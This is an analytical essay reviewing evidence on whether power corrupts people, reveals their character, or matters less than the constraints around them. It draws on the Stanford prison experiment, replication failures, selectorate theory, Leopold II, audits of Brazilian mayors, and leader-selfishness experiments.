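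David Owen, a doctor who had been Britain's foreign secretary in the 1970s, proposed that long tenure can cause a disorder. He and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson described this "hubris syndrome" in the medical journal *Brain* in 2009. They listed fourteen signs, including identifying oneself with the nation, speaking in the royal "we" and being certain that history or God will vindicate one's decisions. A diagnosis requires at least three signs, including at least one of the five that are not also signs of an existing personality disorder. After reviewing a century of American presidents and British prime ministers, Owen and Davidson concluded that David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush had developed the syndrome.

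In their account, it is a syndrome of power because it appears only after someone takes office, usually after years of success with few constraints, and tends to fade once they leave. Ordinary personality disorders, by contrast, are usually visible by early adulthood and persist.

There are good reasons to doubt hubris syndrome as a diagnosis. Owen and Davidson did not examine these leaders. They relied on biographies and public records, and they already knew how each career had turned out, which makes it easy to see hubris in a leader who started an unpopular war. Nine of the fourteen signs overlap with existing disorders, mostly narcissistic personality disorder, so some of these leaders may have been narcissists before they gained power but had to hide it until they won. It is also unclear what it means when the signs fade after a leader leaves office, because people without power have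 fewer chances to act on hubris. Neither of the main diagnostic manuals includes the syndrome.

Hubris syndrome is useful mainly as a description of something that can go wrong over time. If Owen is right about the timing, modest behavior in the first year after a sudden gain in power is weak evidence of how someone will behave in the tenth.

### The Stanford Prison Experiment

The most famous evidence that power changes people comes from a study that suddenly gave ordinary young men a great deal of power. In August 1971, the psychologist Philip Zimbardo recruited male students through a newspaper advertisement for a two-week study of prison life. His team screened them for physical and psychological health and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a basement at Stanford University. According to MacLellan's summary, guards made prisoners do push-ups, refused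 to let them use the toilet and forced them to sleep on concrete. Zimbardo stopped the study after six days.

Guards and prisoners had been assigned at random, so the guards' cruelty could not reflect a prior difference between the two groups. Zimbardo concluded that the situation had overpowered the guards' personalities. According to *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed*, by 2007 he was using that conclusion to explain corporate fraud, military torture and even genocide.

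However, the guards did not act on their own. Thibault Le Texier, a French researcher, studied the experiment's archives and recordings and interviewed participants for a 2018 book, and summarized his findings in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). The experimenters had told the guards what kind of results they hoped for and instructed them on how to treat the prisoners. *Rethinking the nature of cruelty* (2019), a separate analysis of the archive, also concluded that experimenters directly encouraged guards to act tough. Some guards therefore probably thought they were helping with valuable research.

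The BBC prison study, which the psychologists Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran in 2001, shows what can happen without such coaching. They randomly divided fifteen men into guards and prisoners. They gave the guards better conditions and control over rewards and punishments, but did not tell them how to behave. The guards were uneasy about using their authority and never formed a united group. The prisoners did, and they overthrew the system within days. The study was filmed for television, though, so the guards may have behaved better than they would have in private.

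The people who volunteered for Zimbardo's Stanford prison experiment may also have differed from people in general. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland (2007) placed two recruitment advertisements for a psychological study, identical except that only one mentioned prison life. People who answered the prison version scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and the desire for some groups to dominate others, and lower on empathy and altruism. Zimbardo's screening for mental health would not have removed such differences, since all of these people could be mentally healthy. Random assignment would not have removed them either, because it makes guards and prisoners similar to each other but not to people in general.

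By Zimbardo's own account, only about a third of the guards were cruel, while others stuck to the rules or did small favors for prisoners. So even taken at face value, the experiment did not show that power makes everyone cruel. It still shows that some young men with sudden power over others will mistreat them if the people in charge approve. But this is mainly evidence about the influence of superiors, and someone who gains supreme power has no superiors.

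### Recalled power and failed replications

In many experiments on power, researchers asked some participants to write for a few minutes about a time they had power over someone else, and others to write about a time someone had power over them or about an ordinary day. The task gave participants no actual power. It was a form of priming, which means bringing an idea to mind in the hope that it will influence what people do next.

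The best-known result concerns perspective-taking, or considering how things look to someone else. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues had participants draw a capital E on their own forehead after the writing exercise. They could draw it to read correctly either to themselves or to a person facing them. About 33% of those who had recalled having power drew it to read correctly to themselves, compared with 12% of those who had recalled lacking it. In another of the paper's experiments, participants read a message that seemed sarcastic only to someone with private information. Those who had recalled having power were worse at taking into account that the recipient did not have this information.

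If this were right, someone who gained power could still care about other people but stop noticing their point of view, and so harm them without meaning to.

The result has not replicated well. Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the task with the message at twenty universities and online, with 2,969 participants. They found an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error that included zero, whereas the original effect was large, at 0.77. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead task in person and with American and British participants online. Only the American online group showed a difference in the predicted direction. Overall, the odds ratio, which is 1 when two groups behave the same, was 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33.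 The original percentages imply a ratio of about 3.6, or 0.28 if the groups are compared the other way round, both outside that interval.

In an older experiment that MacLellan describes, Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park (2001) found the opposite of what this account predicts. They had participants exchange emails as either a professor or a student, and those playing the professor remembered more of the details. Responsibility for other people may sometimes make powerholders pay closer attention to them.

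Recalling power has also failed to produce effects unrelated to morality. In 2012, Pascal Burgmer and Birte Englich reported that it made people much better at golf and darts. Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, found an effect on motor skill of only 0.09 standard deviations in 603 people, again with a margin of error that included zero. The exercise may have failed because it changed little besides what people wrote. In Cusack and colleagues' first study, independent raters could easily tell which participants had written about having power, but those participants did not report feeling significantly more in charge of the situation they had described than the others did.

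Researchers who use the method have offered explanations for failed replications. Lammers and colleagues found that its effects depend on how easily people can think of a time when they had power, so replications may fail in groups who find it hard. *Social and Personal Power*, a reply by the original researchers to a failed replication of another study of recalled power, argues that most of the new results supported theirs and blames the rest on an unreliable measure and altered instructions. These explanations may be correct in particular cases, but if small changes in wording or in how easily a memory comes to mind can remove the effect, it is a poor guide to what happens when someone gains control of an army.

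The argument over power is part of a larger one about priming. In *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) pooled 351 studies in which researchers exposed people to ideas such as achievement, money or God, and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. They argued that the effect survived corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. *Priming*, a later post on the Replication Index blog, disputes this on the grounds that only three of the 224 reports were preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to a plan in advance, and that the average effect in those three was about 0.02. It argues that averaging many biased studies makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

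Three reports are too few to settle what priming in general can do. But the critic is right that a positive average across such different studies doesn't show that any particular method works. Recalled power has to be judged on its own record, which is poor for perspective-taking.

### How much of the case depends on real power

Among the proposed routes, the evidence for weaker perspective-taking relies most on studies in which people recalled having power. The evidence for entitlement comes from people who were promised a role that never began. The findings on contempt and moral reasoning come from people who had actual control, within a simulated job in one case and over other students' earnings in the other, but each rests mainly on one experiment. Research on flattery and hubris syndrome concerns leaders with far more power than any experimenter could give. These studies involve the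 most realistic power, but because researchers cannot assign it at random, they are the least able to rule out that the leaders already had these traits before they gained it.

Foulk describes a field experiment that followed 108 managers and other leaders at their own workplaces over ten working days. On half of those days, they did an exercise designed to make them feel powerful. On those days they reported treating colleagues worse and felt that colleagues were ruder to them. The managers had real subordinates, but the experiment varied only the feeling of power, and the results depend on their own reports.

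That experiment also bears on whether better people stay better than others once they have power, which most research on this view ignores. Agreeable managers, who care more about getting along with others, changed less on the days when they felt powerful. If power generally changes kinder people less, it would widen the gap between good and bad leaders even as it made the average leader worse. Kipnis attributed contempt to the tools supervisors use, not to how kind they are, so his explanation gives no reason to expect kinder supervisors to change less. Neither his experiment nor Giurge and colleagues' compared people of different character, so they don't show whether the kindest supervisors would have felt the least contempt or the most principled students would have had the smallest drop in moral reasoning.

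## The view that constraints matter more than character

On the third view of power, people in power do what they can get away with, which depends on who can punish them and whose support they need. Kipnis's supervisors could cut a worker's pay without asking anyone, and the leaders studied by Giurge and colleagues decided alone how to divide the money. On this view, that freedom explains more about their conduct than their character does, or any change that power made to their character.

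This view can be correct even if some people are more selfish than others. In the earlier committee example, with a shift of 0.5, choosing the best of ten candidates cut the risk of disaster from 6.7% to 2.0%. If the committee had instead chosen at random, but courts and auditors had halved the spread of conduct around its average, the risk would have been about 0.13%. Only evidence can show whether real constraints are that strong.

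### Madison on ambition and virtue

James Madison made the classic case for relying on constraints in *The Federalist 51* (1788), one of a series of newspaper essays urging New Yorkers to ratify the American constitution. Madison thought that a government had to be strong enough to control the people and also had to control itself. In his view, elections were the main way to make a government control itself, but experience had shown that they were not enough.

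Madison proposed dividing power between branches of government and giving the officials in each both the means and a personal motive to resist the others. A senator who enjoys being important will defend the Senate against a president who tries to bypass it, even if the senator cares little about liberty. For this to work, officials in each branch should have as little say as possible over who serves in the other branches and what those people are paid. Madison described this policy as using rival interests to make up for "the defect of better motives".

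Madison still thought character mattered. Less than two weeks later, in *The Federalist 57*, he wrote that a constitution should first find rulers with the most wisdom and virtue, and then take precautions to keep them virtuous in office. He expected voters to choose fairly well and representatives to feel grateful to them, but he also expected this gratitude to fade as representatives exercised power. He therefore wanted elections frequent enough that representatives would have to think about losing office before that happened.

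### Why the number of supporters matters

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two other political scientists set out a formal theory of how the need for support affects rulers. In the theory, the selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues define the winning coalition, in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a military dictatorship it might be a few dozen officers, and in a democracy it is often millions of voters.

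A ruler with $100 million could spend it on roads and clinics worth $500 to every citizen or divide it among supporters. If the ruler needs only a hundred supporters, each would get $1 million and would much prefer the cash. If the ruler needs a million supporters, each would get only $100 and would prefer the roads and clinics. A completely selfish ruler would therefore pay off the hundred but build roads and clinics for the million.

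The ruler with a hundred supporters doesn't have to give them all of the money. Anyone who switches to a rival risks losing their privileges, because the rival could find other supporters. If the rival chose a hundred people at random from a selectorate of 10,000, a defector would have a 1% chance of being included. Supporters therefore stay loyal for much less than $1 million, and the ruler can keep the rest. Members of a large coalition have less to lose by switching, since they can use the roads whoever is in power. Their leader has to spend nearly everything to keep them satisfied, and may still lose office. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, points out the perverse result that leaders who govern well tend to lose power sooner than those who govern badly.

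The theory also predicts that autocrats will behave better at first. In their first year or two they are more likely than democratic leaders to lose power, because their supporters don't yet know whether they can deliver the promised rewards. New autocrats therefore have reason to act like democratic leaders until they are secure. This is another reason not to trust good behavior soon after a sudden gain in power, since it may end once the ruler needs less support, even if the ruler's character stays the same.

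The theory assumes that all leaders want to stay in office and then to control as much money as possible. Because it leaves character out, it could only show that character is unimportant by predicting conduct well without it. Even Bueno de Mesquita makes an exception for rulers with small coalitions, who have money left over and can spend it on the public if they want to. He cites Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Deng Xiaoping of China as rulers who did, but thinks that most autocrats simply steal. Others, such as Mao Zedong, seem to have wanted to help the poor but had disastrous ideas about how.

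### Leopold II in Belgium and the Congo

Leopold II was king of Belgium from 1865 to 1909. From 1885 to 1908 he also personally owned the Congo Free State in central Africa. He is an unusually good test of the theory because he ruled two countries at the same time under very different constraints.

In Belgium, Leopold had considerable power and twice removed governments whose policies he disliked. But under the constitution he inherited, governments also needed the support of an elected parliament. Bueno de Mesquita credits him with backing a large public works program in 1886 and an 1889 law banning factories from employing children under twelve. He also supported giving more men the vote.

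In the Congo, Leopold depended only on the armed men who enforced his orders. His government set rubber quotas and paid its police, the Force Publique, low salaries plus commissions on what they collected. No law restrained them. They beat, mutilated and killed people who did not bring enough rubber, and cut off hands as proof of how many supposed rebels they had killed. As many as ten million people may have died, but the number is very uncertain because nobody had counted the population beforehand. Leopold never visited the Congo, and he gave it up only when foreign outrage and the Belgian parliament forced him to.

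In *Dateline Congo*, Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the difference between good and bad rule depends on "how many people a leader has to keep happy". Leopold's case does show that the same person can behave acceptably under one set of constraints and monstrously without them. Differences in personal character cannot explain the contrast between Belgium and the Congo, since he ruled both. The case also shows that a track record can mislead. When Leopold took control of the Congo in 1885, he had been a head of state for twenty years, but only in Belgium, where other people could stop him.

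The case can't show that anyone else would have done the same in the Congo, because nobody of different character was in Leopold's position there. Bueno de Mesquita thinks the real Leopold was probably the murderous one, because in the Congo he was free to choose. This is very close to the view that power reveals character. Belgium and the Congo also differed in more than Leopold's supporters. In the Congo he was robbing foreigners of another race whom he never saw. Belgium's reforms were partly the work of its politicians, so they may be weak evidence of what he was like.

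To address race, Bueno de Mesquita compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, a Congolese officer who took power in 1965. Mobutu also relied on a small group of supporters, ended competitive elections and stole enormous sums, so a ruler did not have to be a European racist to loot the Congo. But by Bueno de Mesquita's figures, Mobutu was responsible for hundreds of thousands of deaths and Leopold for millions, a large difference that racism, character or circumstances could help explain. Two notorious rulers are also a poor sample of what people do with unchecked power.

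The theory's wider evidence came from statistical comparisons of many countries, which contained a serious mistake. Countries with large winning coalitions are usually democracies, so researchers have to separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy's other features. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) showed that the original method credited coalition size with every effect it shared with those features. When they corrected this, 33 of the 70 results they checked lost statistical significance or reversed direction. The original estimate that the largest coalitions add about 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times too high.

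In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted the criticism of their method but reported new tests and maintained that coalition size does predict how much a government provides for the public. Their dispute with Clarke and Stone is mainly about which part of democracy leads governments to provide more for the public, so it is less damaging to the general view that constraints matter. But comparing officials within one country gives better evidence, because countries differ in so many ways, including the kinds of people who reach power.

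### Brazilian mayors who could not run again

*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2010) compares first-term and second-term mayors in Brazil, where mayors can serve only two terms in a row. First-term mayors have to think about the next election, while second-term mayors mostly don't, since few later return or run for higher office.

In 2003, the federal government began choosing towns by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan read the reports on 496 towns and calculated how much of the audited money was lost to rigged contracts, inflated prices or theft. In one town, officials advertised contracts for school lunches an hour before the deadline, and the only bidder was a firm owned by the mayor's brother.

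Corruption affected about 7.4% of the audited money under second-term mayors. The share was 1.9 percentage points lower under first-term mayors, a reduction that Ferraz and Finan put at 27%. The gap grew to 2.7 points when they accounted for differences between the towns and between the mayors.

The two groups of mayors could have differed in other ways, so Ferraz and Finan made several further comparisons:

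| Possible explanation | Comparison | Gap in corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Towns that re-elect mayors are more corrupt | Towns where the mayor narrowly won or lost re-election | 2.8 to 4.7 points |
| Re-elected mayors are more skilled politicians | First-term mayors who went on to win re-election | 4.0 points |
| Mayors learn to steal with experience | First-term mayors who had been mayor before | 3.8 points |

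The gap remained each time, although the estimates from close elections are imprecise and the lowest could be due to chance. The last comparison also suggests that having held power before does not by itself explain the extra corruption. This doesn't rule out the view that power changes people, because the experienced first-term mayors had spent at least four years out of the job, and any effect of power on them might have faded.

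A better reason to think elections were responsible is that second-term mayors were worse only in ways voters were likely to notice. Ferraz and Finan separately counted less visible violations, such as spending health money on teachers' salaries or failing to store medicines properly. First-term mayors committed just as many of these. If power had made second-term mayors generally careless or dishonest, these violations should have risen too. Experimenters can test this more directly by varying whether anyone can see what a participant does.

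For anyone judging a candidate by past conduct, the most troubling part of the study is its theory. In Ferraz and Finan's model, some mayors are honest and never steal, while corrupt ones behave well in their first term if a second term is worth more to them than what they could steal now. The chance that a mayor with a clean first term is really honest is then:

**honest share ÷ (honest share + corrupt share × fraction of corrupt mayors who hold back)**

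The more effective a constraint is, the less people can learn about someone from good behavior under it. Suppose half of all mayors are honest. If elections deter only a tenth of the corrupt ones from misconduct in their first term, a mayor with a clean first term has a 91% chance of being honest. If elections deter nine tenths of them, the chance is only 53%, barely above the original 50%.

Elections can also work by removing corrupt mayors. In towns without a local radio station or newspaper, second-term mayors were almost 10 points more corrupt than first-term mayors. In towns with one, the gap was only 1.4 points, partly because second-term mayors there were less corrupt than those elsewhere. Ferraz and Finan attribute this to better-informed voters, who recognize corrupt mayors and vote them out before they reach a second term. If they are right, some of the benefit of elections comes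 from choosing better people, as Madison hoped, and the study only partly supports the view that constraints matter more than character.

The prospect of re-election removed about a quarter of the corruption but doesn't explain the rest. Auditors also found no corruption in about a fifth of the towns. Ferraz and Finan didn't measure the mayors' honesty beforehand, so their study can't show whether character or re-election mattered more.

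### European monarchs and their parliaments

*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025), a study of hereditary rulers, comes closer to comparing the effect of the person with the effect of constraints. It covers 339 reigns in 13 European states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. Ottinger and Voigtländer took each ruler's intelligence grade from the work of Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist writing in the early twentieth century, and measured how much territory and urban population each state gained or lost during the reign.

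Historians might rate a king as clever because his country did well. To get around this problem, Ottinger and Voigtländer used royal families' habit of marrying relatives. Children of close relatives have a higher risk of genetic disorders that impair intelligence, but royal families didn't know this, and heirs took the throne whether or not they were capable. Inbreeding therefore made differences in rulers' ability somewhat random. Charles II of Spain was the son of an uncle and niece, and his family had intermarried for so long that he was as inbred as a child of siblings. He didn't speak until he was four, and Spain declined under him.

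Ottinger and Voigtländer used only the differences in rulers' ability that inbreeding could predict, and estimated that a ruler one standard deviation more able gained about 16% more territory and 14% more urban population. They then split the rulers by whether they faced substantial limits on their authority, usually from a parliament. When an unconstrained ruler was one standard deviation more able, territory grew by about 14% more and urban population by about 16% more. Greater ability made no detectable difference to either among constrained rulers.

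This result is less certain than the first. Inbreeding was a weak predictor of how ability and constraints worked together, so the estimates for constrained rulers are rough. In a simpler comparison using Woods's grades directly, constraints weakened the link between ability and territory but not between ability and urban population. Still, a second measure, based on how often parliaments met, gave results similar to those of the main analysis.

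The study is about intelligence. Woods tried to leave moral qualities out of his grades, and conquering a neighbor's cities is not good evidence of good character. The study shows that who ruled could matter a great deal, but mattered less when other people shared control. It seems reasonable to expect the same of honesty or cruelty, since a parliament that can block a foolish war can also block a vicious one. But it can also block good plans, and the constrained monarchs' states seem to have gained as little from a brilliant ruler as they lost from a dull one.

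### Where character still matters

If constraints reduce the influence of the person in charge, character should matter most where constraints are weakest. A dictator's honesty, for example, should matter more than that of a mayor whose town has good auditors. In the committee example, choosing the best of ten candidates instead of a random one lowers the risk of disaster by 4.7 percentage points when nothing restrains the winner. If constraints halve the effects of both character and chance, the same choice lowers the risk by only about 0.1 points.

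The view that constraints matter more than character is therefore most convincing for ordinary officials and least reassuring about people with very great power. Its more basic weakness is that powerful people can often change their own constraints. According to Bueno de Mesquita, leaders who are free to choose prefer to depend on as few supporters as possible, and usually share power only when they can neither defeat nor buy off those who threaten them. Leopold had long wanted a colony, complained openly about the limits that Belgium's constitution placed on him, and set up a state in the Congo where he had no such limits.

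Charles I of England dissolved parliament in 1629 and ruled without one for eleven years. England fell from 5 to 1 on the seven-point scale that Ottinger and Voigtländer used for constraints on rulers. They used scores from five to ten years before each reign, partly because a ruler's own actions might affect later scores.

If one powerholder in five managed to remove the constraints in the committee example, the overall risk of disaster would rise from 0.13% to about 1.4%, even if these people were no worse than average. More than nine tenths of that risk would come from them. Their real share would probably be higher, because someone who shuts down courts is probably worse than average. Under strong constraints, the most important thing to know about a candidate may therefore be whether they would leave those constraints in place. Honesty with money and kindness to colleagues may not reveal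 this.

Even a ruler who ignores the law is constrained by needing other people's money, work or loyalty. Charles I had to recall parliament in 1640 because he needed money for a war. Mobutu fell when he became terminally ill and his soldiers could no longer expect him to reward them. Advanced AI could reduce this need for other people. The constraint also depends on what those people are willing to do. A ruler whose army will follow any order as long as it is paid has to find the money, but can still use the army cruelly.

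## Whether honest people stay honest when given power in experiments

If power reveals character, only people who were already dishonest should get worse once they have it, but if power changes people, honest people should get worse too. Two studies measured honesty, or something close to it, and their results seem to conflict on which is right.

### Moral identity and selfishness

One of them measured moral identity, or how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. A common questionnaire for this, by Karl Aquino and Americus Reed, lists nine qualities, including honesty, fairness and kindness. People then rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "Having these characteristics is an important part of my sense of self."

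In *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment with a game in which people could take from a shared resource at the group's expense. In both studies, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly when they felt powerful, while those with a strong one acted less selfishly. Chen and colleagues had found a similar difference between people who expect favors to balance out and people who respond to others' needs.

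DeCelles and colleagues explain the split by moral awareness, which means noticing that a decision has a moral side. Feeling powerful increased moral awareness in people with a strong moral identity and reduced it in people with a weak one. For example, a manager with a strong moral identity who gained power might think harder about how to divide a bonus pool fairly, while one with a weak moral identity might increasingly see only a sum of money. Disinhibition explains why people act on wishes they already have, but this finding suggests that power also changed how people thought, by affecting whether they saw a moral question at all.

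The main weakness of this evidence is that it concerns the feeling of power, which is only moderately related to holding power. In the survey, employees who felt powerful may also have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

### Leaders who controlled other people's money

Bendahan and colleagues gave people actual control over others' earnings. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned 162 of 478 Swiss business students to be leaders, and each leader decided once how to divide money. Leaders had one or three followers and chose from three or four options, a design that Giurge and colleagues later borrowed. The table shows estimates from Bendahan and colleagues' statistical model of how likely leaders were to choose either of the selfish options.

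| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Leaders with the most power were twice as likely to be selfish as those with the least. Having more followers had about as large an effect as having an extra option. Giurge and colleagues confirmed the effect of the extra option but not that of more followers.

Bendahan and colleagues measured honesty in their second experiment, but not in the first. Several weeks beforehand, 240 students took a HEXACO personality test, which includes honesty, and gave saliva samples for measuring testosterone. On the day of the experiment, the students played a short game with real money. The researchers asked what they would do if a partner trusted them with money and the researchers then tripled it. They could send back half of what they had or keep everything, and 58% chose to keep it all.

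The researchers then asked what a responsible leader should do when dividing money with a follower. About 81% of those polled named the default option, 16% named the generous one and 3% named the selfish one. Among the 168 students who became leaders, 4% had called the selfish option responsible. The researchers announced the overall results before the game began, so every leader knew what the others considered responsible.

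Each leader made five decisions in each of three stages. At first, every leader had one follower. The default option gave the leader 100 points and the follower 70, with 100 points worth $2. The selfish option gave the leader 150 points and the follower 10. For 96 leaders, the number of followers and the options stayed the same in all three stages. The other 72, chosen at random, got two more followers in the second stage. In the third stage, they also got a very selfish option, which gave the leader 250 points and each follower 10.

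Among leaders who had not called the selfish option responsible, 47% of those with low power never took a selfish option in the last two stages, compared with 19% of those with high power. Most leaders in both groups therefore broke their own standard at least once.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of power. By chance, the leaders who were about to gain power were already more selfish in the first stage. The averages and correlations that Bendahan and colleagues report make it possible to work out how often each group was selfish:

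| Average number of selfish choices out of five | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders with low power throughout | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Leaders who gained power | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Gaining power added about one selfish choice in five, after adjusting for the initial difference. This increase is roughly half a standard deviation, the same as the shift in the earlier committee example.

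### Why "did not shield" doesn't mean "did not matter"

Bendahan and colleagues found that honesty did not detectably reduce the effect of power on leaders, although they had expected power to corrupt mainly the less honest ones. They concluded that honesty "did not shield leaders" from corruption. Honesty did predict how selfish leaders were at the start. A leader one standard deviation more honest than an otherwise similar leader began about a third of a standard deviation less selfish (a standardized effect of −0.33).

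The results suggest that power made leaders behave worse on average, but that more honest leaders still tended to behave better than less honest ones. In the third stage, each extra standard deviation of honesty went with about half a selfish choice fewer out of five. Among leaders who had gained power, one who was a standard deviation above average in honesty would have made about 2.5 selfish choices, compared with about 3.5 for one who was a standard deviation below.

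The honest leader with power still behaved better than the dishonest one, but worse than an average leader without extra power, who made 1.4. A leader would have had to be about two standard deviations above average in honesty to cancel out the effect of power, and only about one person in 44 is that honest.

Leaders' behavior in the first stage was a much better predictor. The number of selfish choices they made in that stage correlated at 0.79 with the number they made in the third. This figure probably overstates how well leaders' ranking by selfishness held up after a gain in power, because it includes the 96 leaders for whom nothing changed. The first stage was also very different from an ordinary track record, because leaders already had complete control over an anonymous follower. Their choices therefore showed how they used a little unchecked power.

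The honesty test, by contrast, correlated with selfish choices at −0.30 in the first stage and −0.22 in the third, both typical for a personality questionnaire. If the results apply more widely, how someone uses a small amount of unchecked power would predict how they use more of it far better than a test would.

There is also reason to doubt that honesty gave no protection, because the estimate of how it changed the effect of power was very imprecise. The estimate is compatible with an extra standard deviation of honesty weakening the effect of power by about 30% or strengthening it by about half.

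The way Bendahan and colleagues scored selfishness may also have hidden some of honesty's protective effect. They counted the selfish and very selfish options equally, so a leader who went from taking an extra $1 to taking an extra $3 did not count as getting worse. A leader who had been selfish five times out of five in the first stage could not get a worse score. If power reveals character, dishonest people should become much greedier once they can, and this scoring would have missed much of that change.

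One measured trait, testosterone, did change the effect of power. Selfishness rose with power in leaders with high and low testosterone, but the effect was more than twice as large in the high group. This broadly agrees with Mead and colleagues' weaker evidence on testosterone and entitlement. Men averaged more than five times as much testosterone as women, but a model that separated men from women gave almost the same estimates.

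Bendahan and colleagues also write that honest leaders "rather easily changed their moral perspectives" after getting power, but their experiment can't show this because they asked about moral standards only before the game. A leader might have taken the money while still believing that the default was right. Giurge and colleagues' test of moral reasoning is better evidence that power changes what people think is right.

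### How power could corrupt people with spotless records

Bendahan and colleagues' theory of why power corrupts helps to explain how a ranking can survive while the average gets worse. In simplified form, it is:

**satisfaction = money received − guilt per point × points taken beyond the norm**

The norm is the most that people think is acceptable for a leader to take. Leaders take more than that only if each extra point is worth more to them than the guilt it causes. Bendahan and colleagues assume that power reduces this guilt.

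Suppose that taking one extra point causes Ann 0.8 points' worth of guilt, Ben 1.5 and Carla 4. At first only Ann takes more than the norm allows, because only her guilt is worth less than the point she gains. If power halves everyone's guilt, it falls to 0.4 for Ann, 0.75 for Ben and 2 for Carla. Ben then starts taking more too, but Carla still doesn't. The three still rank in the same order, but the group behaves worse because Ben now breaks the norm too.

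Before gaining power, Ben and Carla had equally clean records, even though Carla was much more resistant to temptation. Someone choosing a leader could have used their records to tell them apart only if they had faced a temptation strong enough for Ben to give in. The example assumes that power cuts everyone's guilt by the same proportion, which Bendahan and colleagues did not test. If power made Carla more aware of her moral duties, as DeCelles and colleagues' results suggest it might, the gap between her and the others would widen.

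### Temptation and diluted harm

The second experiment changed more than the leaders' power. The selfish option took 60 points from the follower when a leader had only one, but 20 from each when there were three. Leaders who would not leave one person with almost nothing might have been willing to take a little from several. The very selfish option then took 60 points from each follower, as the selfish option had in the first stage, but gave the leader three times as much extra money.

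Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge that adding followers reduced the harm to each one. They did this to keep the leader's gain and the followers' total loss constant. If each follower had still lost 60 points, leaders with more followers would have had more money to gain. The researchers also point out that real powerholders often spread harm across many people. An official who steals tax money takes very little from each citizen but may do enormous damage overall.

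That is a good defense of the experiment's realism, but it doesn't help to decide whether power changes people, because someone whose character stayed the same might still act more selfishly for a larger reward. In the second experiment, selfish choices rose by about 0.8 out of five when leaders got the very selfish option, which offered a larger prize. They rose by only about 0.3 when leaders got more followers, and that increase could be due to chance.

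The first experiment better separates the effect of a larger prize from that of spreading the harm over more people. Some leaders had the very selfish option but only one follower, who would lose 180 of 190 points. These leaders were still more likely to be selfish than leaders without the option (59% compared with 39%), so a larger prize was enough to make a difference even when the harm fell on one person.

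The effect of the larger prize shouldn't be dismissed as a flaw, because having more options is part of having power. People who run governments and large companies face bigger temptations than other people. But as in Giurge and colleagues' experiment, the larger prize may only have revealed what some leaders were already willing to do.

### The chance to exploit others

Barends, de Vries and van Vugt (2019), in *Power influences the expression of Honesty-Humility*, propose the power-exploitation affordances hypothesis, a version of the view that power reveals character. An affordance is an opportunity that a situation gives people to act on a trait. On this hypothesis, people low in Honesty-Humility may behave much like everyone else until power gives them the chance to exploit others.

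In Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, honesty was no more closely related to selfishness after leaders gained power than before, which seems to count against the hypothesis. However, even the low-power leaders could take nearly everything from a follower who had no way to respond. The experiment compared people who could exploit one person with people who could exploit three, and included no one who was unable to exploit others.

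Two games provide that comparison. In the dictator game, one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has to accept it. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything, so even a greedy person has a reason to offer a reasonable share. If Barends and colleagues' hypothesis is right, people low in Honesty-Humility should give much less in the dictator game than they offer in the ultimatum game, while people high in it should give about the same in both.

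This could also explain why DeCelles and Bendahan reached such different conclusions. Honesty may make the most difference when people first become able to take advantage of someone, and its effect may grow little as they gain power over more people. No study here has tested that directly. If it is true, a candidate's honesty would still help predict their behavior after a large gain in power, but it wouldn't become more useful as the power grew.

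### Moral values and tiredness

Powerful people often work long hours and make many decisions, which could weaken their self-control. In *Out of Control!?*, Joosten, van Dijke and colleagues (2015) tested whether tired people with a strong moral identity still help others. In their first study, 84 Belgian students completed Aquino and Reed's moral identity questionnaire and, a day later, did the usual writing exercise about having or lacking power.

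Next, the students spent five minutes clicking on every letter "e" in a text. Half then continued as before. The others followed a new rule about which "e"s to skip, which meant resisting the habit they had just formed. Finally, Joosten and colleagues asked the students how many minutes, up to an hour, they would give to unpaid experiments for doctoral students who needed participants. The average offer was 21 minutes, and 16 students offered nothing.

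Among students who had recalled having power, the harder task reduced help from those with a weak moral identity by about 22 minutes in the statistical model, but had no clear effect on those with a strong moral identity. These results fit the idea that moral people keep behaving well under strain even when they feel powerful.

In a second study, Joosten and colleagues surveyed 94 employees and asked a colleague of each to rate the employee's helpfulness. The pattern was similar. Among employees who felt powerful, tiredness was linked to lower helpfulness ratings only in those with a weak moral identity. Ratings by colleagues are better evidence than employees' descriptions of themselves, but 893 employees had agreed to take part, and only these 94 found a colleague willing to join them.

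The first study is less convincing. It relied on recalled power, a method with a poor replication record, and psychologists dispute whether using self-control depletes it. Students with a weak moral identity who had recalled lacking power offered about 14 minutes more after the harder task. That difference could be due to chance, but it is about two thirds the size of the main result. These students' moral identity was also weak only relative to the others', since the average score was 6.2 out of 7 and a student one standard deviation below average scored about 5.6.

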